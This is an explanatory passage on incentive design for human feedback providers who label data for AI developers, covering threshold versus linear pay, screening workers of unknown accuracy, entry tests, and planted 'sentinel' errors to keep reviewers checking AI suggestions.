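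Leniency is less attractive when limited liability is so severe that even the lowest permitted pay leaves a careless worker better off than not working. Every lucky pass then adds to what the principal must pay. Frick and colleagues show that the best pass mark in this case balances the two kinds of mistake, which puts it at about 37 out of 50 in the example. If the worker is also risk-neutral, the best rule pays the bonus only for a perfect record. A provider at η = 0.9 would have a perfect record in under 1% of weeks, so the bonus would have to be very large.

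The same reasoning applies to choosing checks. Frick and colleagues compare two checks. Committed workers pass the first 99% of the time and careless ones fail it 80% of the time. For the second, committed workers pass 80% of the time and careless ones fail 99% of the time. With enough data, the principal prefers the first. This favours very clear gold questions, at least if careless workers guess on them.

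The advantage of threshold bonuses shrinks as the available commitment levels get closer together. If the only alternative to 90% commitment is 0%, every 1.3 extra checks eventually halve the shortfall. If the provider can also choose 80%, halving it takes about 66 extra checks, and if they can choose 89%, about 6,000. Liu and colleagues add that a coarse list of levels may leave out the one that would suit the principal best, so a threshold bonus can approach its benchmark quickly even when that benchmark is worse than it would be with the missing level included.

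### Which assumption fits feedback work

A provider who reads each pair of answers can easily do slightly less, for example by skimming the last few items of a shift or skipping the second half of long answers. Their choice of effort is therefore close to continuous, which favours linear pay.

Other choices lower accuracy sharply, such as running a script that clicks at random or sharing an account with an untrained friend. A lenient threshold bonus deters these well, because a provider who does either would fail far more checks than a tired but honest one. A principal worried about both kinds of choice could use linear pay and dismiss anyone whose pass rate falls below a very low threshold.

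To work just above a pass mark, providers would also have to know the mark, the number of checks and roughly how often their careful and careless answers pass. A new provider probably doesn't know all this, so their effort may respond less precisely than the model predicts. Experienced providers who share what they have learned could come closer to the prediction.

Showing providers their results during the week creates another problem. Someone who learns on Thursday that they have already passed 42 checks cannot gain more from a threshold bonus and can answer at random on Friday. With linear pay, Friday's checks still affect what they earn. Frick and colleagues allow the agent to adjust effort a few times within the pay period, and threshold bonuses keep their advantage if the worker has to pass a separate test for each part of the period. But with T parts, the exponential rate falls to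 1/T of its original value. The principal could also withhold all results until the end of the week.

### Thresholds under a budget cap

A limit on the largest possible payment can also favour threshold bonuses. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a client who pays a provider to train a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. The client cannot see how much training data the provider chooses to collect, so the client tests the classifier on held-out examples and pays according to how many the classifier gets right.

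The provider is risk-neutral and can't receive less than zero, and the client can't pay more than a budget B. If the provider has two options, the smallest budget that secures the more expensive one is

B = (difference in cost) / (total variation distance),

where the total variation distance measures how easily the test can tell the options apart, from 0 to 1. The client pays all of B when the result is more likely under the expensive option and nothing otherwise. This is the rule that statisticians use to choose between two hypotheses with the smallest total chance of error. With more than two options, a threshold remains best if higher scores always point to more data and the returns to extra data diminish in a certain way.

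In the feedback example, working at η = 0.9 costs the provider $405 more than tossing coins. Fifty checks at m = 0.9 distinguish these two options almost perfectly, so a threshold bonus needs a budget of only about $405. Linear pay that starts at zero needs a maximum of $1,000, because coin tossing already earns half the maximum. This result depends on the cap and the small number of options, so it doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who assume that providers dislike risk and can fine-tune their effort.

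Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld also tested what happens when the client has to predict how accuracy grows with data. A slightly pessimistic prediction lowered accuracy a little, but even a slightly optimistic one made it collapse, because the provider could not expect to reach the threshold and so collected as little data as possible.

The same danger exists with feedback. Suppose the principal believes m is 0.9 when it is really 0.65. With linear pay of $40 per pass, the provider would reduce commitment from 90% to 65%. With the bonus for 42 passes out of 50, even full commitment would earn the bonus only about half the time, and the provider would do better to stop trying. A principal with a poor estimate of m has a good reason to choose linear pay, whichever rule is better in theory.

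### An illustration: the best number of checks

The convergence rates don't include the cost of a check, so by that measure more checks are always better. Once each check has a price, there is a best number of checks. The calculation below illustrates this with the invented provider above and is not a result from Liu and colleagues.

If each check costs k, the weekly cost of checks and of compensation for risk under linear pay is about

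k·n + ρs² / (2·I·n).

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

n* = s·√(ρ / (2·k·I)).

At $4 a check, the best number of checks is about 7 a week for m = 0.9 and about 24 for m = 0.4. Each check at m = 0.4 contains about one thirteenth as much information as one at m = 0.9, but the principal buys only about 3.6 times as many, because any further check would cost more than the risk it removes.

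With 7 checks at m = 0.9, linear pay costs the principal about $50 a week in checks and extra pay. The best threshold bonus, paid for passing at least 6 of the 7, costs about $58. On a weekly wage of $2,000, the choice between them hardly matters, though it matters more when checks are cheap enough to use in large numbers. Even then, the difference in the example is only a few dollars a week, so the principal may care more about which rule still works well if the estimate of m is wrong.

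Seven checks cover 0.7% of the week's items, compared with 56% in the earlier example of single-item pay. A failed check now costs the provider more than $250, compared with $2.24 in that example. A provider would want to dispute such a failure, especially on a contested item, and handling disputes would raise the real cost of a check. A principal that also uses checks to correct mistakes would want more than seven.

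The number of checks needed also depends on what they are for. Telling a fully committed provider from one at 80% can take hundreds of expert checks, as the earlier calculations showed, but motivating a provider takes far fewer. Providers know their own effort and respond to the average effect of the checks, even if the principal can't confidently judge them from one week's results. A company that can't afford to assess every provider weekly may therefore still afford good incentives. With gold questions, the principal still needs at least the few tens recommended earlier.

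A principal can decide how many checks to make as the results come in. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes let the principal watch a noisy record of the agent's work, at a cost that grows with time, and decide when to stop. They find that the best contract is then base pay plus a single bonus. A developer could similarly stop checking a provider once their record was clearly good or bad, and spend the savings on borderline cases. Spreading costly checks over months of employment is a harder problem, which *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) leaves open.

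## Screening providers whose accuracy is unknown

The pay rules so far assume that the principal knows how accurate a careful provider can be, but the principal usually doesn't know this about a new recruit. One applicant may get 95% of items right when working carefully and another 60%, and both may call themselves experts. The principal can test them, or it can offer terms that only the more accurate applicant would accept.

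To separate ability from effort, we first assume that everyone who takes the job works carefully. Each provider has a fixed accuracy, a, which only the provider knows. The principal pays a base, s, for every item and a bonus, b, for each item it checks and finds correct.

### Who accepts the offer

The provider expects to earn s + v·b·a on an item and spends c on effort. If the best alternative use of the time is worth u, the provider accepts when

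s + v·b·a − c ≥ u.

Solving for a gives the participation cutoff, the lowest accuracy at which someone accepts:

a* = (u + c − s)/(v·b).

A provider above the cutoff gains v·b·(a − a*) per item compared with the alternative, where v·b is the average bonus per item for a provider who is always right.

Suppose effort costs 50 cents and the alternative is also worth 50 cents. Very different contracts then have the same cutoff.

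| Base pay (s) | v·b | Cutoff | Gain per item at 95% accuracy | Cutoff if the alternative is worth 51 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.25 | 80% | 19 cents | 81% |
| $0.60 | $0.50 | 80% | 8 cents | 82% |
| $0.96 | $0.05 | 80% | under 1 cent | 100% |

All three contracts attract the same people, but a stronger bonus pays accurate providers more than the minimum they would accept. If screening were the only goal, a high base and a weak bonus would therefore be better. The reason to offer a strong bonus is to make careful work worthwhile.

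The contract with the five-cent bonus would probably fail in practice, although it looks cheapest. If a provider's alternative is worth one cent more than the principal thinks, only a perfectly accurate provider accepts. People's alternatives differ by far more than a cent, so this contract would mostly select people with poor alternatives.

A moderately weak bonus also saves on checks. If the principal can't pay a bonus above B, a cutoff of a* requires a verification rate of at least

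v = (u + c − s)/(a*·B).

With a $5 cap, the principal has to check 25% of items if it pays no base and 10% if it pays a 60-cent base. If each check costs $4, paying the base saves the principal 60 cents an item on checking, far more than the 11 cents it saves on the pay of a 95% accurate provider.

### When accurate providers have better offers

Accurate people may also be able to earn more elsewhere. Suppose the alternative is worth $0.10 + a, so someone with 95% accuracy could earn $1.05 in the time an item takes and someone with 60% accuracy only $0.70. With effort still costing 50 cents, a provider accepts when

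s − 0.60 ≥ (1 − v·b)·a.

If v·b is below $1, the right-hand side grows with accuracy, and the most accurate providers are the first to refuse.

| Base pay (s) | v·b | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.50 | Providers with 80% accuracy or less |
| $1.10 | $0.50 | Everyone |
| $0.60 | $1.00 | Everyone, with no gain over the alternative |
| $0.40 | $1.25 | Providers with 80% accuracy or more |

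With the weak bonus, the principal can attract the best providers only by paying enough to attract everyone, and a provider who is 50% accurate then gains 25 cents an item. The best providers become the easiest to attract only when the share of items checked times the bonus (v·b) exceeds $1, because the expected bonus then rises faster with accuracy than outside pay does. If the bonus is capped at $5, the principal has to check more than 20% of items.

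Unreliable checks raise the minimum v·b. If checks are right 90% of the time, one more percentage point of accuracy raises the chance of passing by only 0.8 points, so v·b has to exceed $1.25. On preference items where careful people split almost evenly, passing depends so little on ability that a bonus hardly helps to screen providers.

*Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies firms that pool data to train a shared model. A firm that collects data more cheaply has a better outside option, because it would also make more profit alone. In the paper's example, a firm that pays 0.02 for each unit of data could make a profit of about 55 by training its own model, and a firm that pays 0.01 could make about 64. Whether a feedback provider's outside options also rise with ability depends on the skill. A good contract lawyer can earn more from clients, but someone who is good at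 spotting stilted prose may find that no other employer pays extra for it.

### Providers who accept the job and then guess

So far everyone has been assumed to work carefully, but a provider can also guess, which takes no effort and is right half the time. A guesser earns 62.5 cents an item with no base and v·b of $1.25, and 85 cents with a 60-cent base and v·b of $0.50. If everyone's alternative is worth 50 cents, nobody refuses either offer. The stronger bonus in the first offer leads providers who are more than 90% accurate when careful to work carefully, while the rest guess, but under the second offer even a provider who would be perfectly accurate prefers to guess.

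To keep guessers out, the principal needs s + v·b/2 to be no more than u. It also needs a careful provider at the cutoff to accept. Together these conditions require

v·b·(a* − ½) ≥ c.

For a cutoff of 80%, v·b has to be at least $1.67, which requires base pay of about −33 cents. Providers would have to pay 33 cents for each item before starting it, which limited liability forbids. If their alternative were worth 83 cents instead of 50, base pay could be zero. So these terms keep guessers away only if they have a reasonably good alternative. Guessers are also harder to deter because guessing takes less time than careful work.

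Whether people accept a contract also depends on what they believe. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) ask in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* whether a client who doesn't know what experts or charlatans believe can write a contract that every expert accepts and charlatans refuse. They define an expert as someone who can find things out. For example, two advisers might give the same odds on the result of a clinical trial, but only a specialist could design and interpret a pilot study that improves the estimate.

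In one of their examples, there are two possible outcomes and two theories, each giving a different outcome a 75% chance. The adviser can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times out of four. Suppose, using invented prices, that the study costs the adviser $1. The client pays the adviser $7.50, and the adviser names the outcome they think less likely and pays the client $16 if it happens. Without the study, an adviser who thinks both outcomes equally likely expects to lose 50 cents. Running the study lowers the chance of the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8, so the adviser expects to gain 50 cents after paying for it.

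If experts couldn't learn anything new, they would value a contract exactly as charlatans with the same beliefs do. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that every charlatan would then accept any contract that every expert accepts. Learning makes some screening possible, but in the example, a charlatan who is convinced that one outcome has a 30% chance still expects to gain $2.70. They also prove that every contract acceptable to all experts is acceptable to charlatans with some beliefs.

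A lawyer who knows which cases to look up is an expert in this sense. A penalty for wrong answers can attract such people and put off those who know they are guessing, but confident people who can't do the work will still apply. The penalty also has to be large. If it is capped, the contract still works when the cap multiplied by the drop in the chance of a mistake exceeds the cost of learning, which in the example means a cap above $8.

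Limited liability makes this harder, because an adviser who names the wrong outcome has to lose $8.50. The principal could instead promise $16 and withhold all of it after a mistake, but a charlatan who thinks both outcomes equally likely would still expect $8, and would refuse only if the alternative was worth more than that. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) find a similar limit in *Buying Opinions*. A client who eventually sees the right answer can get an expert to do any research and report it honestly, but this can cost more than the research itself if the expert can't lose money and has poor alternatives.

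### Letting providers choose their own terms

A principal can let providers choose from several contracts, which economists call a menu. The aim is self-selection, where providers reveal their ability by the contract they choose. For example, a large bonus for correct items should attract accurate providers more than less accurate ones.

A menu can easily waste money. Suppose everyone works carefully, providers' alternative is worth 50 cents, and the principal offers a choice between the strong bonus with no base and the weak bonus with a 60-cent base. Everyone above 80% accuracy picks the strong bonus because it pays them more, and everyone below 80% refuses both. The principal learns no more than if it had offered only the weak bonus, and it pays a 95% accurate provider 11 cents more.

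An information rent is what people earn above their alternative because the principal can't tell them apart. Wang and colleagues work out who earns it in their data-sharing scheme. A coordinator knows how much data each firm contributes but not what the data cost the firm. It offers a menu of options, each pairing a contribution with a model of a certain accuracy as the reward. Under the best menu, the firm with the highest costs just breaks even, and every other firm is indifferent between its own option and the one meant for the firm with the next-higher costs.

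It follows that a cheaper firm's profit must exceed its more expensive neighbour's by

(difference in cost per unit) × (amount the neighbour contributes).

Suppose careful feedback costs slow providers 50 cents an item and fast ones 40 cents, and both have the same alternative. If the option for slow providers is 500 items a week, a fast provider who took it would gain $50. The option for fast providers must therefore leave them a rent of at least $50 too. If the principal cuts the slow providers' option to 300 items, the rent falls to $30, but the principal loses 200 items of useful work from each slow provider.

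The sacrifice is worth making only if there are enough fast providers. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, offering everyone the same option is more likely to be the coordinator's best choice when high-cost firms are more common. Hidden costs do the most damage when there are few participants and the types are about equally common. Firms have reason to lie if the coordinator simply asks them about themselves, and *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (2024) proves that adverse selection can make such a scheme collapse.

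The rent formula carries over to the number of items providers label, because a developer can count them, but not directly to the providers' accuracy, which the developer has to check. Wang and colleagues' coordinator can also copy a good model at almost no cost and withholds it only to stop firms from choosing the wrong option, whereas a developer has to pay for every bonus.

Screening providers with a menu can distort their work. Yoder's *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers* (2022) studies a funder who doesn't know a researcher's costs, and shows how the need to screen researchers changes the experiments they run. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Researchers* (2023) extends the model to more than two possible states of the world. Better researchers choose more expensive experiments, but these aren't necessarily more informative. Similarly, the providers who pick a developer's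 most demanding option may not supply the most useful feedback.

### When one contract is enough

Whether a menu helps depends on whether the principal can see effort. *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2022) gives an example with two types of worker. Type A's effort costs 1 and succeeds two thirds of the time. Type B's costs 2/3 and succeeds one third of the time. If the principal can see effort, the best menu offers A a payment of 3/2 for success and B a flat 2/3 for effort. Each type's expected pay just covers its effort, neither wants the other's contract, and the principal pays no rent.

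If effort is hidden, both types would take the flat payment and do nothing. The principal then does best with a single bonus for success. If idle workers almost never succeed, the bonus must be about 2 to get B to work, which leaves A with a rent of about 1/3.

Gottlieb and Moreira prove that a single contract is best whenever a job can only succeed or fail. Suppose the principal offers a menu whose bonuses are all smaller than the value of a success, then removes every contract except the one with the largest bonus. Nobody leaves, because pay can't be negative and a worker who makes no effort loses nothing by staying. Workers had already chosen the contract that paid them most for their effort, so at the same effort they now earn less. The larger bonus also leads some of them to work harder, and each extra success is worth more to the principal than the bonus it pays. The best single contract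 has no base pay, the opposite of what screening alone would favour. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) also finds, under a technical assumption, that a single contract is best when there are only two outcomes.

A check of feedback usually has two possible results, so a developer has good reason to start with one contract for everyone. But the proof assumes that workers are risk-neutral and that taking the job costs them nothing, whereas feedback providers give up other work. Gottlieb and Moreira show that their result can fail when taking part has a cost, even if the only outcomes are success and failure. It can also fail when workers dislike risk, because some may value high base pay as insurance.

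Menus can also help when checks have more than two results. In another of Gottlieb and Moreira's examples, each type of worker is especially likely to produce a different result, and the best menu lets each type choose which result earns a bonus. A developer might similarly let a doctor earn bonuses on medical items and a lawyer on legal ones. But *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) proves that with many types of worker, even approximating the best menu is computationally intractable in general. In the worst case, a menu can earn the principal at least twice as much as the best single contract, but the paper leaves open how much larger the gap can be.

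A single reward can still get different behaviour from different people. In *Strategic Information Revelation in Crowdsourcing Systems Without Verification*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2021) model workers who are rewarded for matching the majority of the others. Some workers are more accurate than others when they try, and anyone who doesn't try is right half the time. If the reward is large enough, everyone may try. Under some conditions, a moderate reward leads only the more accurate workers to try, while the others guess. Nobody trying is always a possible outcome too, but they assume that workers settle on the outcome that is best for all of them.

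Having a larger number of accurate workers can even make this platform worse off, because each additional one improves the combined answer less, while the cost of motivating them may grow considerably. In the model, the platform knows how many accurate workers it has, but the workers don't. A developer with months of check results may be in the same position, and might be tempted to exaggerate the group's accuracy so that providers expect careful answers to match one another. Huang and colleagues find that exaggerating always benefits the platform if workers believe what it tells them, but not always if they allow for its reasons to lie. The guessers remain a problem for a developer because they still collect the reward about half the time.

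### Entry tests and trial periods

A test can keep out people whom the pay terms alone would attract. Suppose applicants answer 20 gold questions and need at least 17 correct answers to pass. For anyone who gets the job, it is worth $50 more than their alternative. The test is unpaid and takes $20 worth of each applicant's time and effort.

| Accuracy | Chance of passing | Expected gain from applying |
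|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | −$15 |
| 80% | 41% | $1 |
| 95% | 98% | $29 |

People who are 70% accurate don't apply if they know their own ability. If the test cost applicants nothing, they would all take it. With nine of them for every applicant who is 95% accurate, about half of those who passed would be 70% accurate. The test therefore screens partly by discouraging less accurate people from applying.

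The $50 prize may not cost the principal anything extra, because incentives for careful work often leave providers with a surplus anyway. But an unpaid test also deters good providers who have well-paid alternatives. Repeated attempts also make the test less effective. Someone with 70% accuracy who can open five accounts has a 43% chance of passing at least once.

*Signaling Design* (2025) describes an extreme form of costly test, in which a school charges a fee equal to everything a good graduate can earn and requires almost no work. As long as the work is slightly easier for good students, only they enrol. A developer can't easily charge job applicants such a fee, so the test has to take up their time instead.

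A principal can also offer a choice of tests. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) designs a menu of tests in which people pay a fixed cost to take part and earn a reward if they pass. Their choice of test reveals what they know. With the 20 gold questions, the developer could offer $60 for at least 19 correct answers or $40 for at least 17. Someone with 95% accuracy would choose the harder test, expecting $44 from it and $39 from the easier one. Someone with 80% accuracy would choose the easier test, expecting $16 from it and $4 from the harder one.

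Passing a screening test shows that an applicant can do the work, but not that they will keep doing it carefully. A trial period tests recruits on real items, but it costs more. If an expert checks a recruit's first 20 items at $4 each, the principal spends $80 on checking, not counting the recruit's pay. Recruits may also work unusually carefully until the trial ends, so the principal still needs to check some items afterwards.

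*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which built a dataset on whether AI agents leak private information, screened people throughout the work. It first ran three small studies with five people each to improve the task. An AI model then read the explanation that accompanied every judgment and flagged the vague ones. Researchers reviewed people with many flags and discarded all of a person's work if they confirmed it was poor. Discarding everything makes sense if the quality of a person's work is consistent, but it wastes good items if someone was merely careless for an afternoon. Because the AI model judged explanations, an accurate person who writes tersely might attract more flags than an inaccurate one who writes well.

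### Checking what providers claim about themselves

It would be cheaper to ask providers how accurate they are and verify only some of their claims. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) works out how few checks this needs. In its example, students report their own marks on a home exam, and the teacher can call some of them in to retake it. The paper requires that honesty is always a best choice and that honest people never receive less than they deserve.

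For providers, suppose the principal wants to pay 95 cents an item for 95% accuracy, 90 cents for 90%, and so on. It sets a cutoff, γ, at 80%. Anyone who claims 80% or less receives 80 cents and faces no check. Anyone who claims a higher accuracy, t, receives the pay they ask for, but the principal tests them with probability

(t − γ)/t.

A provider receives nothing if a test contradicts their claim. A claim of 95% accuracy triggers a test about 16% of the time, so a provider who makes that claim falsely receives 95 cents 84% of the time, or 80 cents on average. Every false claim above 80% has the same average, so nobody can earn more on average by lying than by admitting to 80% or less.

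Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule with the same guarantees can reduce both checks and overpayment. They calculate that, with the actual distribution of scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, a teacher could retest only 20% of students and still keep the average overstatement below 5% of the grade. The rule's guarantee of honesty doesn't depend on knowing how scores are distributed, but the principal needs that knowledge to choose the best cutoff.

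The rule pays someone with 50% accuracy 80 cents, so it would attract the weak providers the principal wants to avoid. If the principal hired only those who claimed more than 80% accuracy, weak providers would again have a reason to lie. Even ignoring effort, the principal would have to test about 47% of those who claimed 95% to deter someone whose alternative is worth 50 cents. An entry test would probably be a cheaper way to keep weak providers out.

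The rule also needs a test that reveals the truth exactly. A provider who is 95% accurate will often score 93 or 97 on 100 items, and taking away their pay for that would be unfair. When tests are noisy, Meir and colleagues can ensure only that honest people receive enough on average, and their methods need negative payments. Under limited liability, which rules out such payments, they suspect that no method does better than choosing at random between checking everyone and trusting everyone. Their rule is therefore better suited to claims with a clear answer, such as whether a provider has a licence to practise law, than to a claimed accuracy of 95%.

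## When providers can copy an AI assistant

Even a provider who passes every entry test has little reason to work carefully when an AI assistant has already filled in an answer that is probably right. Major labelling platforms let developers show providers such suggestions to review and correct. For example, the assistant might suggest that a summary leaves nothing out. Checking this may take ten minutes of reading the original document, while accepting the suggestion takes one click.

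### Why a better assistant makes care more expensive

Suppose the assistant's suggestion is wrong with probability p. The provider chooses an effort level, e, between 0 and 1, which is the probability of catching and correcting a wrong suggestion. The final answer is wrong only if the assistant makes a mistake and the provider misses it, so its accuracy is

1 − p(1 − e).

Accuracy is 1 − p without effort and 1 with full effort. The gap is therefore p, which shrinks as the assistant improves.

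Suppose effort e costs the provider e²/2 dollars an item, and the principal pays R dollars for each correct item. More effort raises the provider's expected pay at a rate of Rp and its cost at a rate of e, so the provider chooses e = Rp. To have 80% of wrong suggestions corrected, the principal must pay R = 0.8/p.

| Assistant's error rate | Pay per correct item | Expected pay per item | Expected pay per corrected mistake |
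|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4 | $3.84 | $24 |
| 10% | $8 | $7.84 | $98 |
| 2% | $40 | $39.84 | $2,490 |

The effort costs the provider only 32 cents an item in every row. But at a 2% error rate, a provider who accepts every suggestion earns $39.20 an item, and careful work adds only 64 cents. The price of a corrected mistake rises about a hundredfold when the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, because each item costs ten times as much and there are a tenth as many mistakes to correct. These figures leave out the cost of checking which items are correct.

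This is the human-AI contracting paradox, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school described in 2025. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". Even if people and AI together would produce the best work, a rational firm might delay adopting better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already modelled a principal who may invest less in an AI system's reliability to keep a human agent working.

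Choosing a worse assistant would be a mistake in the example above. If an assistant has a 20% error rate and the provider catches 80% of its mistakes, 4% of answers are still wrong, at a cost of $3.84 an item. An assistant with a 2% error rate leaves only 2% wrong with no help from the provider.

An assistant whose mistakes are easy to predict would be more useful. Suppose its error rate is 2% overall, but all the mistakes fall in a recognisable tenth of the items, where it is wrong 20% of the time. The principal can accept the suggestions on the other items and pay $4 per correct item on the risky tenth. Providers still correct 80% of the mistakes, but the average pay across all items falls from $39.84 to $0.38. Knowledge at Wharton recommends this kind of specialisation, although it also warns that modern AI tools tend to fail unpredictably.

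### How far the paradox extends

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that, when providers are risk-neutral, the expected pay needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p under every payment rule that is linear in the number of correct items. This includes a rule that pays only for the correct items the principal checks.

The paper then considers any rule under which an extra correct item never lowers pay, including threshold bonuses. Expected pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero, at least in proportion to log(1/p) for risk-neutral providers. This growth is much slower, since cutting the error rate to a tenth adds a fixed amount to log(1/p).

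The logarithm comes from the slope of w(x), the expected pay of a provider with accuracy x. Extra effort raises accuracy only in proportion to p, so the slope must be at least proportional to 1/p to keep the provider working. The share of answers that are still wrong, 1 − x, is also proportional to p at a given level of effort. The slope must therefore be at least proportional to 1/(1 − x) at every level of accuracy, and integrating this bound gives a logarithm.

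The theorems also apply to ordinary gold questions, because someone who copies an assistant with a 2% error rate gets 98% of them right. This person would answer all of 50 gold questions correctly 36% of the time, or 90% of the time if the assistant's error rate were 0.2%. Choosing gold questions by an AI model's confidence, as Liu, Cai and colleagues do, may make the problem worse, because an assistant is probably right on nearly all questions chosen this way.

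Both theorems assume that pay can't fall below zero. If the principal could impose penalties, it could pay 48 cents an item and charge the provider $40 for each wrong answer. If the assistant gets 2% of items wrong, a provider who catches 80% of its mistakes would get 0.4% wrong and lose 16 cents an item on average. The remaining 32 cents exactly covers the cost of effort. Without penalties, the principal has to create the same $40 difference between right and wrong answers by paying $40 for nearly every item.

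The proof of the logarithmic bound also requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. A principal who knows the error rate can do much better by tying pay to a large batch. Suppose the error rate is 2% and a provider labels 1,000 items. The principal checks 50 at random and pays about $974 if all 50 are right and nothing otherwise. The provider then does best by catching 80% of wrong suggestions, and expected pay is about 80 cents an item.

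However, if the assistant were wrong on only 1% of items, the provider would catch only about 35% of its mistakes under this bonus. Even at the expected error rate, a provider working as intended would miss the bonus 18% of the time. As the assistant improves, pay that depends on accuracy requires either more money or more checks. If the assistant's error rate fell to 0.2%, for example, the principal would need 500 checks to keep expected pay at 80 cents an item.

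### Planting wrong suggestions

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes sentinel tasks as a remedy. The principal deliberately shows a wrong suggestion on a random share, ρ, of items. It already knows the right answers to these items and pays a bonus, b, for each one the provider corrects. Providers know the share and the bonus but not which items are sentinels.

A provider with effort e expects to earn ρbe from the bonus, at a cost of e²/2, and so chooses

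e = ρb.

The assistant's error rate doesn't appear in this formula. If 10% of items are sentinels and the bonus is $8, the provider catches 80% of wrong suggestions. The expected bonus is 0.1 × 0.8 × $8, or 64 cents an item, whether the assistant is wrong on 20% of ordinary items or on 0.2%. Sentinels work because a provider who copies the assistant gets all of them wrong.

Paying for effort may still not be worthwhile. Out of 1,000 items, 100 are sentinels, from which the principal learns nothing new. If the assistant's error rate is 2%, the other 900 contain 18 mistakes, and the provider corrects about 14 of them for a total of $640, or $44 each. At a 0.2% error rate, each correction costs $444, because sentinels keep the price of effort constant while a more accurate assistant leaves fewer mistakes to find. If an uncorrected mistake costs the principal less than the correction does, the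 principal should accept the assistant's answers.

### How providers could beat the sentinels

When an item has only two possible answers, as in an ordinary comparison, a provider can earn the sentinel bonus without reading anything by always rejecting the suggestion. This strategy gets every sentinel right and earns 80 cents an item, while checking honestly earns 64 cents and takes 32 cents' worth of effort. The theory of sentinel tasks excludes this strategy by assuming that a provider who finds no mistake accepts the suggestion.

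The principal can stop providers from rejecting every suggestion by adding gold questions on which the suggestion is right. If a tenth of all items are such questions and each correct answer earns $4.80, someone who rejects everything loses an average of 48 cents an item, just enough to make honest checking equally attractive. Expected pay rises to $1.12 an item but still doesn't depend on the assistant's error rate. Ordinary gold questions still can't stop providers from copying the assistant.

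Providers might also learn to recognise sentinels. If they come to believe that an ordinary item has an 8% chance of being a sentinel instead of 10%, their effort drops from 0.8 to 0.64. Their effort falls to zero only if they can tell for certain which items are ordinary. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* argues that recognising a sentinel should generally require checking the suggestion, which is the work the principal wants done.

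That argument is most convincing when the sentinels are real mistakes that the assistant made and somebody corrected. But a good assistant makes few of them. At a 2% error rate, it makes about 20 mistakes in 1,000 items, while the example needs 100 sentinels. The principal could show the same mistakes to many providers, but they might warn each other. It could also plant new errors, but these may be cruder than real ones. If half the sentinels contain obvious errors, only the other half give providers a reason to read carefully, and effort on subtle mistakes falls to 0.4.

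Crude errors are less of a problem in work such as proofreading, where finding a mistake takes most of the effort. An error that is easy to fix can still be a good sentinel if the provider has to read carefully to find it. Sentinels are harder to design for numerical ratings. If the principal changes a suggested score from 7 to 6, a careful provider may reasonably accept the 6, but a change from 7 to 1 may be obvious.

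Preference items have a similar problem. The principal can call a suggestion wrong only if nearly all careful people would reject it, and wrong suggestions are easiest to notice on such clear items. The assistant's real mistakes are probably more common on closer calls, so providers could do well on the sentinels and still miss many of those mistakes.

Using sentinels also means deliberately misleading the people who do the work, although providers are told that this will happen and how often, because a bonus can't motivate them unless they know about it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* asks anyone who uses the scheme to ensure fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy. Planted errors may also make providers lose trust in good suggestions. In the example with a 2% error rate, about 85% of the wrong suggestions that providers see are planted. If this leads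 them to reject even 2% of correct suggestions, they add more mistakes to the ordinary items than they remove.

So far, the evidence for sentinel pay comes from simulated providers. In one test, providers put in only 25% to 75% of the effort the principal expected, and the scheme still produced more precise estimates than the alternatives. This suggests the principal doesn't need to know exactly how much providers value money or dislike effort. But the simulated providers couldn't reject every suggestion or share lists of sentinels.

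### How people respond to confident advice

Experiments confirm that people try less hard when AI advice looks reliable, but how much less varies a lot. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to classify 30 statements each as true or false. Participants saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could look for evidence online. They earned 35 cents per correct answer and could win a further $20, with better odds for more accurate judgments.

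People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI system gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance. In the model with pay per correct item, effort would have fallen to zero at 100%, because a provider who trusts the system gains nothing by checking its answer. The remaining time includes reading the statement and entering an answer, but people may also have kept checking out of curiosity or doubt. Providers who do the same work for months might check less.

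In a second stage with different participants, Agarwal and colleagues compared each person's performance with and without AI estimates. Showing the estimates cut the average time per statement from about 48 seconds to 45, and reported use of outside sources from 69% of statements to 63%. Accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the drop in effort made people's own information only slightly less accurate.

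Their participants also copied too little. When the AI system gave statements a 24% chance of being true, people classified about 73% of them correctly, but they would have been right 76% of the time if they had called them all false. This was mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out themselves. Wharton describes a similar result from a study by Moehring and others of hundreds of radiologists. Access to an AI tool left the radiologists' average performance about the same, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them. A bonus for correcting wrong suggestions could make people who copy too little even more likely to reject good ones.

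Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which more precise AI advice reduced effort by nearly 40%. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) describes how 181 professional recruiters judged 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability. Collins quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

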